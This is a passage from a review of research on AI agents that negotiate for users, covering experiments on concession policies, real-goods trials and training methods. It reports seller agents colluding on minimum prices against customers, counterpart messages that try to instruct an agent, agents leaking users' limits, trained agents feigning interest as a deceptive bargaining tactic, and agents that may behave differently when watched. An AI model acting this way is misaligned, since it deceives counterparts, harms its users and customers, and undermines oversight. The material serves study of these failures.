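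Later models are much harder to move by pleading. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models buy products from a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, which was instructed to act as a neutral, begging, insulting or unyielding seller. The table shows how much of the possible saving the buyers kept in the deals they closed.

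| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 43.8% | 41.9% | 13.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 42.9% | 40.1% | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 37.0% | 33.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 32.7% | 29.4% | 10.4% | 0.7% |

Liu and colleagues say that buyers facing the begging seller showed "artificial empathy", but the comparison with the neutral seller offers little support for this. Begging raised the seller's share against GPT-5.4 with high reasoning from 56.2% to 58.1%, a relative gain of about 3%. That is much smaller than the 20% gain from 2024, though the games differ too much for an exact comparison.

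Refusing offers worked far better for sellers than begging. The unyielding seller had instructions to reject nearly every offer, and the buyers that still reached a deal with it paid almost their whole budget. The insulting seller also did well, but it may have held its price more firmly too, so we can't attribute its success to the insults.

Paying almost the whole budget is defensible in a single negotiation, since saving 1.6% is better than saving nothing. As a standing policy, it is easy to exploit, because a seller that discovers it only has to keep refusing and doesn't need to lie.

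### Errors that cost users money

An agent can also lose its user's money without much pressure from the other side. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment behind the $900 iPhone that Stanford HAI described. Nine models bought and sold electronics, vehicles and property in every pairing. Both sides knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's budget ranged from 20% below that cost to 20% above the retail price.

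DeepSeek-R1 got an average discount of 6% when it bought from a copy of itself and 17% when it bought from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 got only 3% when it bought from DeepSeek-R1. In general, the choice of seller model mattered more than the choice of buyer model. Changing the seller moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

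The reported loss of up to 14% for users with weak selling agents is a drop in sale price. Their costs stayed the same, so their profit must have fallen by a larger percentage. The average sale in this comparison was worth over a million dollars, so the loss figure mostly reflects property sales and is weak evidence about phone sales.

Zhu and colleagues identified several costly errors:

- **Breaking the budget.** Qwen2.5-7B did this in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other models ranged from 0.4% to 4.8%. It happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so it would hurt users with little money most.
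- **Selling at a loss.** Rates ranged from 0.3% to 7.9%, and were mostly highest when the buyer's budget was too low for any sensible deal.
- **Paying more than the retail price.** Some buyers with large budgets revealed them when the seller asked. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer accepted.
- **Settling early.** Buyers with generous budgets tended to take the first price that fitted. Their discounts were up to 9 percentage points smaller than those of buyers with tight budgets.
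- **Failing to stop.** Some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until they ran out of rounds.

Stronger models have largely stopped exceeding their budgets. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never offered the neutral seller more than its budget, and without reasoning it went over in 0.8% of negotiations. Smaller models still went over often, with Llama-3.3-70B doing so in 15.6% of negotiations.

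The gap between models has not closed in the same way. GPT-5.4 kept 43.8% of the possible saving when it bought from Qwen3-30B, but only 18.2% when it bought from another GPT-5.4. Gaps between models have also appeared in trades of real goods. Early settlement would be a problem for Ana too. If she tells her agent that she would accept $40 rather than lose the bonus, the agent may treat $40 as good enough from the start.

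### What each kind of pressure acts on

Most of these tests vary the counterpart's words and its prices together, so it's unclear which of the two moved the agent. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) separated them. The counterpart followed a fixed program, and each of 205 situations, such as a refund dispute or a bicycle sale, came in seven versions. Four tactics changed only what the counterpart wrote and kept its offers on the same schedule as a cooperative counterpart's. Two other tactics changed how it bargained.

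The test covered 17 models, all of which anyone can download. To succeed, an agent had to reach a deal within its user's limits, or walk away if no such deal existed. It also had to avoid revealing private facts and get the user's approval when needed. The average success rate with the cooperative counterpart was 38%.

| Tactic | What it changes | Change in success (points) | Change in breaches of duty (points) |
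|---|---|---|---|
| Low opening offer, slow concessions | Offers | −7 | +6 |
| False "final" offer | Offers | −9 | +3 |
| Pretext for asking private facts | Words | −3 | +4 |
| False deadline | Words | 0 | +1 |
| Invented legal or policy limit | Words | +1 | 0 |
| Text that tries to instruct the agent | Words | −12 | +16 |

Stronger models may be better at resisting manipulative language. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, businesses put six kinds of manipulation into their descriptions of themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small models were vulnerable to several kinds. But a description is easier to resist than a long argument, and *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites work by Schneider and colleagues in which people exploited models through persistence.

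To see what each pressure depends on, suppose Ana's agent reads everything Ben's agent writes but sets its price using only facts it has verified and offers that bind Ben.

**Sympathy** would not affect this policy. Ana's next offer would be the same however Ben's agent described his unpaid bills. *EmoDistill* (2026) suggests why ordinary models are less safe: their developers train them to be helpful, polite and accommodating, which can become a weakness in bargaining. The size of the effect depends on the model, according to *Deal Me Maybe* (2026). *EvoEmo* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for sequences of emotions that get better prices from other models, so a counterpart doesn't have to guess what works. Against the imagined policy, changing the tone wouldn't help, and the search would have to look for a better sequence of offers. The disadvantage is that the policy also ignores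 real hardship. If Ana would want to give Ben more because he is short of money, she has to say so in her instructions.

**False claims about fairness or need** would not sway Ana's agent as long as the checks work. Suppose Ben's agent says he has another job worth $20. That would change the Nash solution and the rate at which Ana's agent can safely accept a $60 demand. Her agent should ask for the written offer instead of relying on the claim, because Shah and colleagues found that some models invented alternatives they didn't have, o4-mini most of all. No document can confirm a claim about principle, such as that hours ought to count, so Ana's agent can take account of Ben's sincere view only through the binding demand he makes, for instance by accepting $60 some of the time.

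The policy's main drawback in an honest disagreement is that if Ben truly can't accept less than $60 but can't prove it, the policy treats him like a bluffer. A model that accepted his claim might have saved the deal, but it would also have conceded to everyone who made the same claim.

**A false deadline** stated in a message would not change how the policy behaves. In Liu's tests, the counterpart claimed an offer was about to expire when it was going to improve, and this had no effect on average success. If a binding offer includes an expiry date, the offer really will lapse, so Ana's agent should treat it as it would any final demand and apply its usual acceptance rule, without lowering its standard because time is short. The client's own deadline for the bonus should also count, because both agents can check it.

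**An extreme anchor** can shift an agent's concession policy, because an opening demand is itself an offer. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models bargained over a camera with a starting price of either $550 or $520, and the starting price influenced the final price. Buyers also paid less when they made the first offer. In the supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, quantities could change during the talks, but payment stayed tied to the opening proposal.

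Verification doesn't help here. If Ana's agent met a binding demand for $90 halfway, Ben would get $70 even though nobody had said anything false. The formula that turns offers into counteroffers has to protect Ana by starting from her fair point and giving no credit for concessions from an inflated opening. The agent can also ask for the reasons behind the number, which is part of the advice that *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) gave to buyers facing an anchor. If the answer contains a fact the agent can check, the agent has a reason to move.

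Repeated refusal also works through offers. When Ben's agent repeats its demand for $60, Ana's agent has no new facts and no better offer, so only the passing of time should affect what it does. But it can't just hold its position, because in Liu's tests counterparts walked away from 97% of negotiations with a program that never conceded. The better response depended on who was refusing. Private individuals who claimed their offer was final gave way after two firm rejections, and institutions gave way when the agent took the case to someone more senior. The models escalated in only 56% of the cases where it would have helped. Real counterparts won't follow such neat rules, but an agent can at least find out whether an offer is final before it starts conceding.

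**Messages that try to give the agent orders** did more damage in Liu's tests than any other tactic a counterpart used. They would not change the imagined policy's offers as long as no message could alter the rule that sets those offers. This is hard to guarantee when a single model both reads the messages and chooses the price, which is a reason to separate the two tasks.

The policy limits how much the counterpart can change Ana's price by what it says, but her own agent can still harm her by revealing her limit. In one of Liu's examples, a customer wanted a credit from an internet provider, which had offered $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The provider paid exactly $145. In 16 of the 17 models, agents revealed the user's limit more often than they broke it.

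Liu measured how much agents lose when their limit is disclosed by adding a sentence that revealed it to otherwise unchanged negotiations. A careful rule-based program's share of the achievable surplus fell from 70% to zero. Two language models lost about 30 percentage points in cases where the negotiation ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence and the agent hadn't already revealed its limit. These losses are close to the worst case, because the counterpart followed a fixed rule of offering exactly the disclosed limit, while current models often fail to exploit such information.

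### When sellers stop competing

A buyer may face prices that no competition has tested, even when every fact is true and every offer is binding. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

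When the agents had a private channel, they began to cooperate almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, at the expense of customers, who had no part in the agreement. After the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the cent by watching a public board of listings.

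Anthropic also counts the price matching as collusion. Equal prices alone wouldn't prove it, because sellers in full competition would also charge the same price, though one near cost. The explicit agreements on minimum prices are much clearer evidence. The agents' similarity may have made coordination easier, since Anthropic also found that agents built on the same model tend to act alike in the same situation. Sellers in a real market may use different models.

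Price coordination among sellers is a difficult case for an agent that relies on verified facts. A buyer's agent could check five sellers' listings, find that they all charge $90, and conclude that $90 is the fair price. Freelancers' agents could do the same to clients by agreeing on a minimum rate. To detect the coordination, the other side's agent would need evidence from outside the group, such as what the goods cost to make or what an independent seller charges.

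## Trials with real people and real goods

In Anthropic's pricing game and most earlier tests, nobody was going to use the goods, so the researchers had to decide what each deal was worth. In a few trials, agents have bargained for people who owned the goods or would take them home, and who could say afterwards whether they liked the deals.

### A market in one office

Anthropic ran Project Deal among employees in its San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each volunteer had a $100 budget and received it afterwards as a gift card, plus whatever their agent had earned and minus whatever it had spent. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without going back to their users for approval. The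 users then met to exchange the goods.

Four copies of the market ran at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants didn't learn which until they completed a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

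The same people took part in every copy with the same instructions, so Anthropic could estimate what a user gained from having the stronger model. The p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
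| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so these gaps are noticeable but small. Participants averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each in the market that counted, so a user with the weaker agent would lose about $14 over the week through worse prices. That $14 would go to colleagues, leaving the group no poorer. The two missing deals are also a loss to the group, because some of them would have benefited both sides.

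The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. This $5.55 gap probably overstates the Haiku buyer's disadvantage, since the two groups of deals involved different goods. The $2.45 estimate compares prices for the same item, but Anthropic acknowledges that even this may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.

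Haiku opened too low as well as conceding too much. When an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The concession cost the user $5, but the opening price was already $20 below the Opus agent's.

### Sixty-five dollars for a bicycle

One participant, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent posted a plea for any kind of bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend. Celine's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repairs for around $75. Rowan's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and proposed to "meet in the middle" at $55. Celine's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and Rowan's agent agreed at once.

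The phrase made $55 sound like a compromise, although it was an opening offer and nobody had named a lower price. Celine's agent then moved to $65, halfway between $55 and $75. If it had split the difference on any offer, an offer of $45 would have brought the price down to $60, and an offer of $35 would have brought it down to $55. Celine could likewise have gained by asking for more at the start.

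The repairs were the only reason either agent gave for a lower price. Their cost was the one question that evidence could have settled, but neither agent tried to work it out, and they averaged two numbers instead. If new tyres and a latch cost $30, Rowan's agent had a case for taking $30 off a price that assumed a bicycle in good condition. If they cost $5, Celine's agent had no reason to give up $10.

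Rowan's agent also took a risk by announcing its $100 budget. Celine's agent still asked for only $75, perhaps because Celine had suggested that price in her interview, but a more opportunistic seller could have started at $100.

Splitting the difference is a sensible way for two colleagues to agree quickly on the price of an old bicycle. But an agent that always does it costs its user money when counterparts know this and make more extreme opening offers. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, so the trial did little to test this weakness.

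In another copy of the market, a Haiku agent sold Celine's bicycle to Rowan for $38. The $27 difference is about ten times the average effect of the seller's model, so it isn't typical. We can't tell whether the cowboy's hard-luck story helped, because Rowan's agent had the same instructions in every copy.

### Instructions to bargain hard

Participants wanted different things from their agents. Mark told his that he wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", since he would be trading with coworkers. Brian told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." After the trial, Claude read all the interviews and identified the users who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

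Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, their advantage fell to around $1, which could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that could also be due to chance.

Instructions may still make a difference. A rough calculation from the published p-value puts the result for aggressive buyers between about $3.30 saved and $4.50 lost per item. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus instead of Haiku, so aggressive instructions might have helped buyers as much as the better model did. The users also chose their own instructions, and people who ask for a tough agent may differ from others in what they sell or how much they want to keep it.

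Anthropic's book market, Project Swap, is better evidence on this point because the researchers varied the instructions themselves, and the choice of model still mattered more. A user who types "be firm" may therefore get an agent that is much less firm than she expects. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, too, the warmth and dominance of the instructions explained very little of what agents earned.

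A firm that delegates its bargaining to an AI agent must choose which company's model to use, as well as which tier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested model tier, maker and prompt separately in simulated supply contracts. In Project Deal, the researchers randomly varied only the tier, using two Claude models, Opus and Haiku. Opus's advantage over Haiku doesn't show how it would do against another company's agent, which might refuse concessions that both Claude models would make.

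### Losses that users may not notice

Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side and either end meant that it was unfair to one of them. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were worse off.

The average may hide some dissatisfaction. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, low ratings from Haiku's buyers would offset high ratings from its sellers, and the average would be about 4 even if both groups felt cheated.

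The survey also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. With so few people, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. People also got different goods in different markets, and someone who got the lamp she wanted may not have cared that it cost $3 more.

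A user could easily miss a bad concession, since both $38 and $65 are believable prices for a broken folding bike. Celine could find out how much the weaker agent had cost her only because Anthropic had put the same bike through several markets. An ordinary seller sees one price and has nothing to compare it with.

The participants had good reasons to be content with small losses. They had volunteered, they worked for the company that made the agents, and the company had given them the $100. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service. People bargaining with strangers over a month's rent would probably examine the result more closely, though they would find it just as hard to judge.

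### Being generous with someone else's book

Project Swap used no prices. Each participant brought a book to give away, and an agent could make a concession only by accepting a book that its user wanted less.

An agent can do this without knowing it, since the agents misjudged which of two books their users preferred in 39% of cases. Suppose an agent gives up a novel for a history book and considers this a small sacrifice. If the pair is typical, there is nearly a 40% chance that the user preferred the history book. A trade the agent considers a gain has the same chance of being a loss. The mistakes may be concentrated among books the user likes about equally, in which case they would matter less.

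In Project Deal, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well but had no information about his belongings, and no concession policy could have made up for that. A longer interview might have, although it would also give users more room to slant the brief in their own favour.

Project Swap aimed for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. An agent that takes this goal seriously could accept a worse book for its own user so that one of the user's colleagues doesn't leave with nothing. The group may well be better off, since the difference between a first and a third choice is often smaller than the difference between a book and no book, but the agent is giving away something that belongs to its user.

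Mark probably would have agreed to concede for the good of the group, because he told his agent in Project Deal that he saw the market as a chance to help other people explore hobbies. Brian's instructions suggest he would not have. A chat about what someone likes to read doesn't reveal whether she would agree. The interview could include a direct question, such as whether she would take her third choice if that meant someone else got a book at all. Ana's agent could ask whether she would give up $5 to avoid a quarrel with Ben. Without an answer, an agent that concedes for the good of the group leaves the user worse off by following its developer's values or its own defaults.

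### Adviser, coach or delegate

The users in Project Deal couldn't take back control once trading had begun. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) let people decide turn by turn how much control to hand over. They recruited 324 people online to play Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game in groups of three. The results cover the 243 people whose whole group finished. Participants received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their gains and averaged $4.50.

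Everyone played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser recommended a move before the person acted. The coach commented on a move the person had already planned. The delegate made the move itself, and the person could read its reasons but couldn't veto the move. On any turn, people could ignore the help and play by themselves.

| Help available | Group's share of the largest possible gain | Participants who would choose it again |
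|---|---|---|
| None (earlier experiment) | 53.7% | 21.4% |
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44.0% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15.2% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19.3% |

People liked the adviser best, although it barely improved their results. The delegate's advantage over groups without AI is uncertain. The p-value is about 0.03, but it rises to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The groups without AI also came from a separate experiment, though it had the same pay and recruitment criteria.

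The delegates proposed larger and less equal trades than the even swaps that people favour in this game. These trades created more value in total but gave the delegate's own user slightly less on average, which the researchers interpret as a strategic concession to get the offer accepted. For example, a delegate might replace a trade that gives each side 50 cents with one that gives its user 45 cents and the other player 90.

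Other players therefore received much of the benefit. In games where delegates were available, people who never let the delegate make an offer gained 21.8% of the largest possible total, while people who did gained 20.1%. Players without AI had gained 17.9%. Chance could explain these small differences, and people chose whether to use the delegate. But the differences fit the pattern of the trades, where delegate users do a little better and the people around them do better still.

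A user could reasonably accept giving the other side more when this makes a larger total possible, since the user gives up little and a harder offer might have failed. Conceding is less attractive when the total is fixed, as with Ana and Ben's bonus, because every dollar that Ana's agent gives up is a dollar less for her. A model that has learned to concede in the first situation might also do so in the second.

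Participants were much more willing to let AI make offers than to let it respond to them. When the delegate was available, they used it for 48.5% of their offers but only 26.4% of their responses, and they relied on AI less for responses as the game went on. When a coach commented on a planned response, they kept their original answer 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite. People apparently want to decide for themselves whether to accept a deal, which is when a concession becomes final.

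One participant who preferred the adviser explained, "I still have full control." Some of this reluctance may have been sensible. Zhu, Thain and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants that the model outperformed people at this game, and each person had only one game to judge the delegate by. They might have trusted it more after seeing it do well several times, or less after one serious mistake.

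### Whether approval helps

If an agent bargains and the user approves each important concession, the user may approve whatever the agent recommends. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If there are two options and the agent has no influence, analysts should choose the favoured one only about half the time.

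The analysts were at least working in their own profession. Rowan would have known little beyond what the agent reported if it had asked whether to accept $65 for the bicycle. People in *Choose Your Agent* were more independent, but they still sent the adviser's proposed offers unchanged 70.6% of the time. Deferring isn't always a mistake, because the decisions Anthropic was interested in often have more than one reasonable answer. A user might also still object to a plainly bad price.

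Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest that designers could show users what would have happened under a different choice, or give them a short period to veto the delegate's action. The first idea would help with Celine's problem. A user who sees that similar bicycles sold for $60 to $70 can recognise $38 as a poor result, whatever her agent recommends.

A veto period is harder to use in bargaining. If Ana can cancel a deal for an hour after her agent accepts it, Ben's agent doesn't yet have a binding agreement. It may keep a better offer in reserve in case she cancels, or expect her to use the veto to demand more. Ana could avoid this by approving a range in advance, such as anything from $45 upwards, so that her agent's acceptance is final within that range. The agent would then have to keep the range secret.

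Supervision might also change the agent's behaviour. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) is about how a user's presence affects a negotiating agent. If an agent concedes differently when its user is there, a user who watches a few negotiations before leaving it to work alone may misjudge how it will bargain.

### Suppliers, shops and second-hand sellers

Companies have used negotiating software on real contracts for longer. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that hiring more buyers to deal with these suppliers would have cost more than it was worth. Walmart instead used a chatbot that negotiates by text with a person at the supplier.

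According to the 2022 version of their article, Walmart licensed the software, Pactum AI, in 2019, postponed the project because of the pandemic, and began a pilot in Canada in January 2021. It has since introduced the system in three other countries. The article presents automated negotiation as good for both sides, but DeWitt revived the project at Walmart, so he isn't a neutral judge.

The agent has an easier task here than Ana's agent does. If it can't reach a deal with a supplier that already has a contract on standard terms, the two sides can presumably continue on those terms and lose only the possible improvement, whereas Ana and Ben would lose $100 if they failed to agree. A contract also has several terms to trade, such as payment dates and prices, so both sides can gain. Good results with such suppliers therefore wouldn't show that an agent can handle a final demand over a fixed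 sum.

Companies differ in how much they let the software decide. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* from MIT CTL, a logistics research centre. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used partly autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts. Walmart lets its system negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval, within limits the company sets. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) notes that the resulting contracts are binding.

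Those limits protect Walmart from a bad concession, but they can also block a higher price that a supplier sincerely thinks is fair. Even invoices proving that the supplier's costs have risen won't help unless the agent can pass the case to a person with more authority.

At Maersk, the software got better prices after more rounds of negotiation with the same supplier. It may have learned what each supplier values and found better trades, or it may have learned how far each supplier will give way. In the second case, it could learn the same about AI delegates that negotiate for suppliers.

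Some people enjoy testing agents that sell to the public. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked a shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. Reporters have an extra incentive because they want a good story, but ordinary customers also have a reason to try to get goods for free.

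An agent can also miss a good deal when nobody is pressing it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an earlier trial in which Claude ran a small office shop, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. The agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous information, so a general inability to say no doesn't explain its poor trading.

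*FishBargain* (2025) describes an agent for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Its developers found that a language model bargained poorly when it had to do everything, so they used one component to extract prices from the conversation, another to plan the next move, and a third to write the message. This resembles separating reading from pricing, which would protect Ana's agent from persuasive messages, though the protection depends on what the planner takes into account.

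The developers say the system helps people with little time or bargaining skill make more deals. An agent can close more deals just by conceding sooner, so sellers also need to know the prices it gets. Walmart can check for early concessions by comparing thousands of similar contracts, but someone selling one bicycle would need the marketplace or the agent's provider to make the comparison.

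## Training and constraining a delegate's concessions

The automated freight broker that Nguyen and colleagues designed separates pricing from writing more strictly than FishBargain does. A fixed formula sets every price, and a language model, if the operator uses one, only puts that price into words. The formula calculates each offer from the round number and the broker's own price range, so persuasive wording can't change the next offer. The broker uses the other side's price only to decide whether to accept.

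### A formula that sets the price

A freight broker hires trucking companies, called carriers, and haggles with each over the rate for a load. Its software has a lowest plausible rate, a target and a ceiling. Its offers start at the lowest rate and rise towards the target along the time-dependent curve that programmed negotiators have used since 1998. Nguyen and colleagues added a rule that sets the curve's shape parameter, *β*, to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the lowest rate and the target. A 1% gap gives a *β* of 3, so the broker concedes early because haggling can save little, while a 7.5% gap gives a *β* of 0.4, so it makes most of its concessions late.

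The target can move during the talks. In 2026, diesel futures rose 14% in a single day when shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. A jump like that can make the formula lower the broker's offer. Suppose the lowest rate is $1,000, the target is $1,030, and there are ten rounds. The gap is 3%, so the broker concedes steadily and has offered $1,009 by the third round. Then the target jumps to $1,080. The formula responds to the wider gap with a firmer curve, which puts the fourth offer at $1,006.95. The carrier could fairly take a lower offer in a rising market as bad faith.

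The anchor-and-resume rule prevents this. The broker finds the point on the new curve that equals its last offer, rounds up to the next whole round, and continues from there. In the example, $1,009 falls between the fourth and fifth rounds of the new curve, so the broker offers the fifth-round figure, $1,012.60, and then $1,020.49. If the target instead drops below what the broker has already offered, the broker repeats its last offer. Nguyen and colleagues prove that under this rule, no series of price changes can make the broker take back an offer.

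They compared the rule with older ones in 105,000 simulated negotiations, each with one change of target. The share kept is the broker's saving as a percentage of the range between the lowest rate and the ceiling. The third column is the product of the first two.

| Broker's rule | Deals closed | Share kept in closed deals | Share kept over all negotiations | Withdrawn offers per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
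| Yields late | 66.0% | 72.2% | 47.7% | 0.07 |
| Steady | 68.4% | 69.1% | 47.3% | 0.17 |
| Yields early | 72.3% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 0.26 |
| Returns concessions, sometimes concedes first | 66.5% | 69.5% | 46.2% | 0 |
| Anchor-and-resume | 65.1% | 69.0% | 44.9% | 0 |

Anchor-and-resume never withdrew an offer, but it closed the fewest deals and kept the least overall. The test is a little unfair to it, because none of the scripted carriers walks away over a withdrawn offer, as some real ones presumably would. Nguyen and colleagues also say that it had the highest agreement rate on loads with thin margins, at 68.4%. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that always yielding early closes about 72% of deals whatever the margin.

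In a smaller test, a language model with 20 billion parameters set its own prices. It closed 69.6% of deals, compared with 64.4% for the formula, but kept less in each, so the two performed almost equally over all negotiations. The model withdrew an average of 2.6 offers per negotiation, which its instructions did not forbid. Against carriers that barely moved, it closed 33% of deals, compared with 4% for the formula. The model may have closed more deals simply because its instructions allowed it to go up to the ceiling if necessary, while the formula stops at the target, halfway up the range.

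With its sincere demand for $60, Ben's agent would fare like one of the carriers that barely move if it faced a formula like this. Ana's developer would have to write an exception into the code, such as accepting a final $60 demand slightly less than 83% of the time. Software can follow that rule exactly, but it is hard to guarantee that a language model will. The formula can't read Ben's timesheet, though, so the developer would also need a separate channel that passes only checked facts to it.

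### Learning from outcomes

A developer can also let the agent find its own concession policy through reinforcement learning. The agent negotiates many times, a program gives each result a score called a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small neural networks to negotiate. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided books, hats and balls that each person valued differently. Each person valued the full set at 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. A network trained to imitate these dialogues compromised too readily, so the researchers had a copy of it practise against the original for reward.

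The copy beat its practice partner by 7.1 points to 4.2, but against people it averaged 4.3, less than the imitator's 4.7. The practice partner tended to give in when the copy rephrased the same demand, whereas people often preferred to get nothing, and the share of talks that ended in a deal fell from 77% to 67%. When Lewis and colleagues also had the copy simulate the rest of the conversation before each message, it outscored people by 4.6 to 4.2 but reached a deal in only 57% of talks. The two sides together then averaged 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 when people faced the imitator. Some agents also learned to feign interest in worthless items so that they could later give them up as a supposed compromise.

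In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), agents make, accept and reject offers through machine-readable commands and send ordinary messages separately. A seller who writes "I might manage $1,100" has therefore not made an offer, and a program can score every negotiation without interpreting the conversation.

The training had two stages. First, two copies of the model DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with each other, and the researchers trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to reproduce their turns. Then each smaller model bargained against GPT-4.1 for reward. It played each starting position eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above that group's average. The reward had a maximum of 2.5 points:

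- up to 1 for writing commands that worked
- up to 0.5 for consistency, such as not accepting a worse offer than one it had already refused
- up to 1 for its share of the surplus, with 0 if there was no deal.

The table covers negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which a deal was possible. Each cell gives the percentage of deals closed, then the model's share of the surplus in those deals.

| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
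|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% / 22% | 86% / 41% | 70% / 20% |
| 8B seller | 80% / 33% | 70% / 61% | 78% / 32% |
| 14B buyer | 97% / 23% | 72% / 45% | 96% / 22% |
| 14B seller | 97% / 39% | 49% / 58% | 99% / 40% |

Imitation made the models much firmer, but the larger seller lost half its deals. Reinforcement learning then returned the models almost exactly to where they had started. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this reversal to the reward. An agent earns zero for surplus whether it refuses a bad deal or accepts one at a loss, so it never gains by refusing and sometimes gains by closing.

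That explanation fits the 14B seller, whose average take over all these negotiations rose from about 29% of the surplus to 40%. It doesn't fit the others, because the 14B buyer's average take fell from about 32% to 21% and both 8B models lost even more. For those three, training lowered the average take it was supposed to raise. The other parts of the reward, which make up 1.5 of the 2.5 points, may have dominated, since an agent that settles early has fewer chances to write a faulty command or contradict itself.

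The models' behaviour changed in stages during reinforcement learning. They spent roughly the first 20 steps learning to write valid commands. Over the next 20, the rate of deals beyond their own limits fell from over 30% to under 5%. After that they began to open ambitiously, concede gradually and walk away, though the final scores suggest this gained them little. Scoring loss-making deals as zero affected the smaller model. When no price suited both sides, the 8B seller still struck a deal in 4% of cases before training, 0.5% after imitation learning, and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it hadn't trained against, the final rate was 6.5%.

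### The score for walking away

Other researchers have scored failed talks differently. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters to maximise the share of the possible saving it kept. No deal scored zero and exceeding the budget scored as low as −1, so walking away was better than overspending. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, gave their sellers −0.3 for no deal, while even the worst possible contract scored zero. If Ana's agent scored her share of the bonus on that scale, it would need at least an 87.5% chance of getting $50 to turn down $40. If no deal scored zero, it would need only 80%. The score for no deal is therefore part of the concession policy, and Tabacof and Joglekar say they never tuned theirs.

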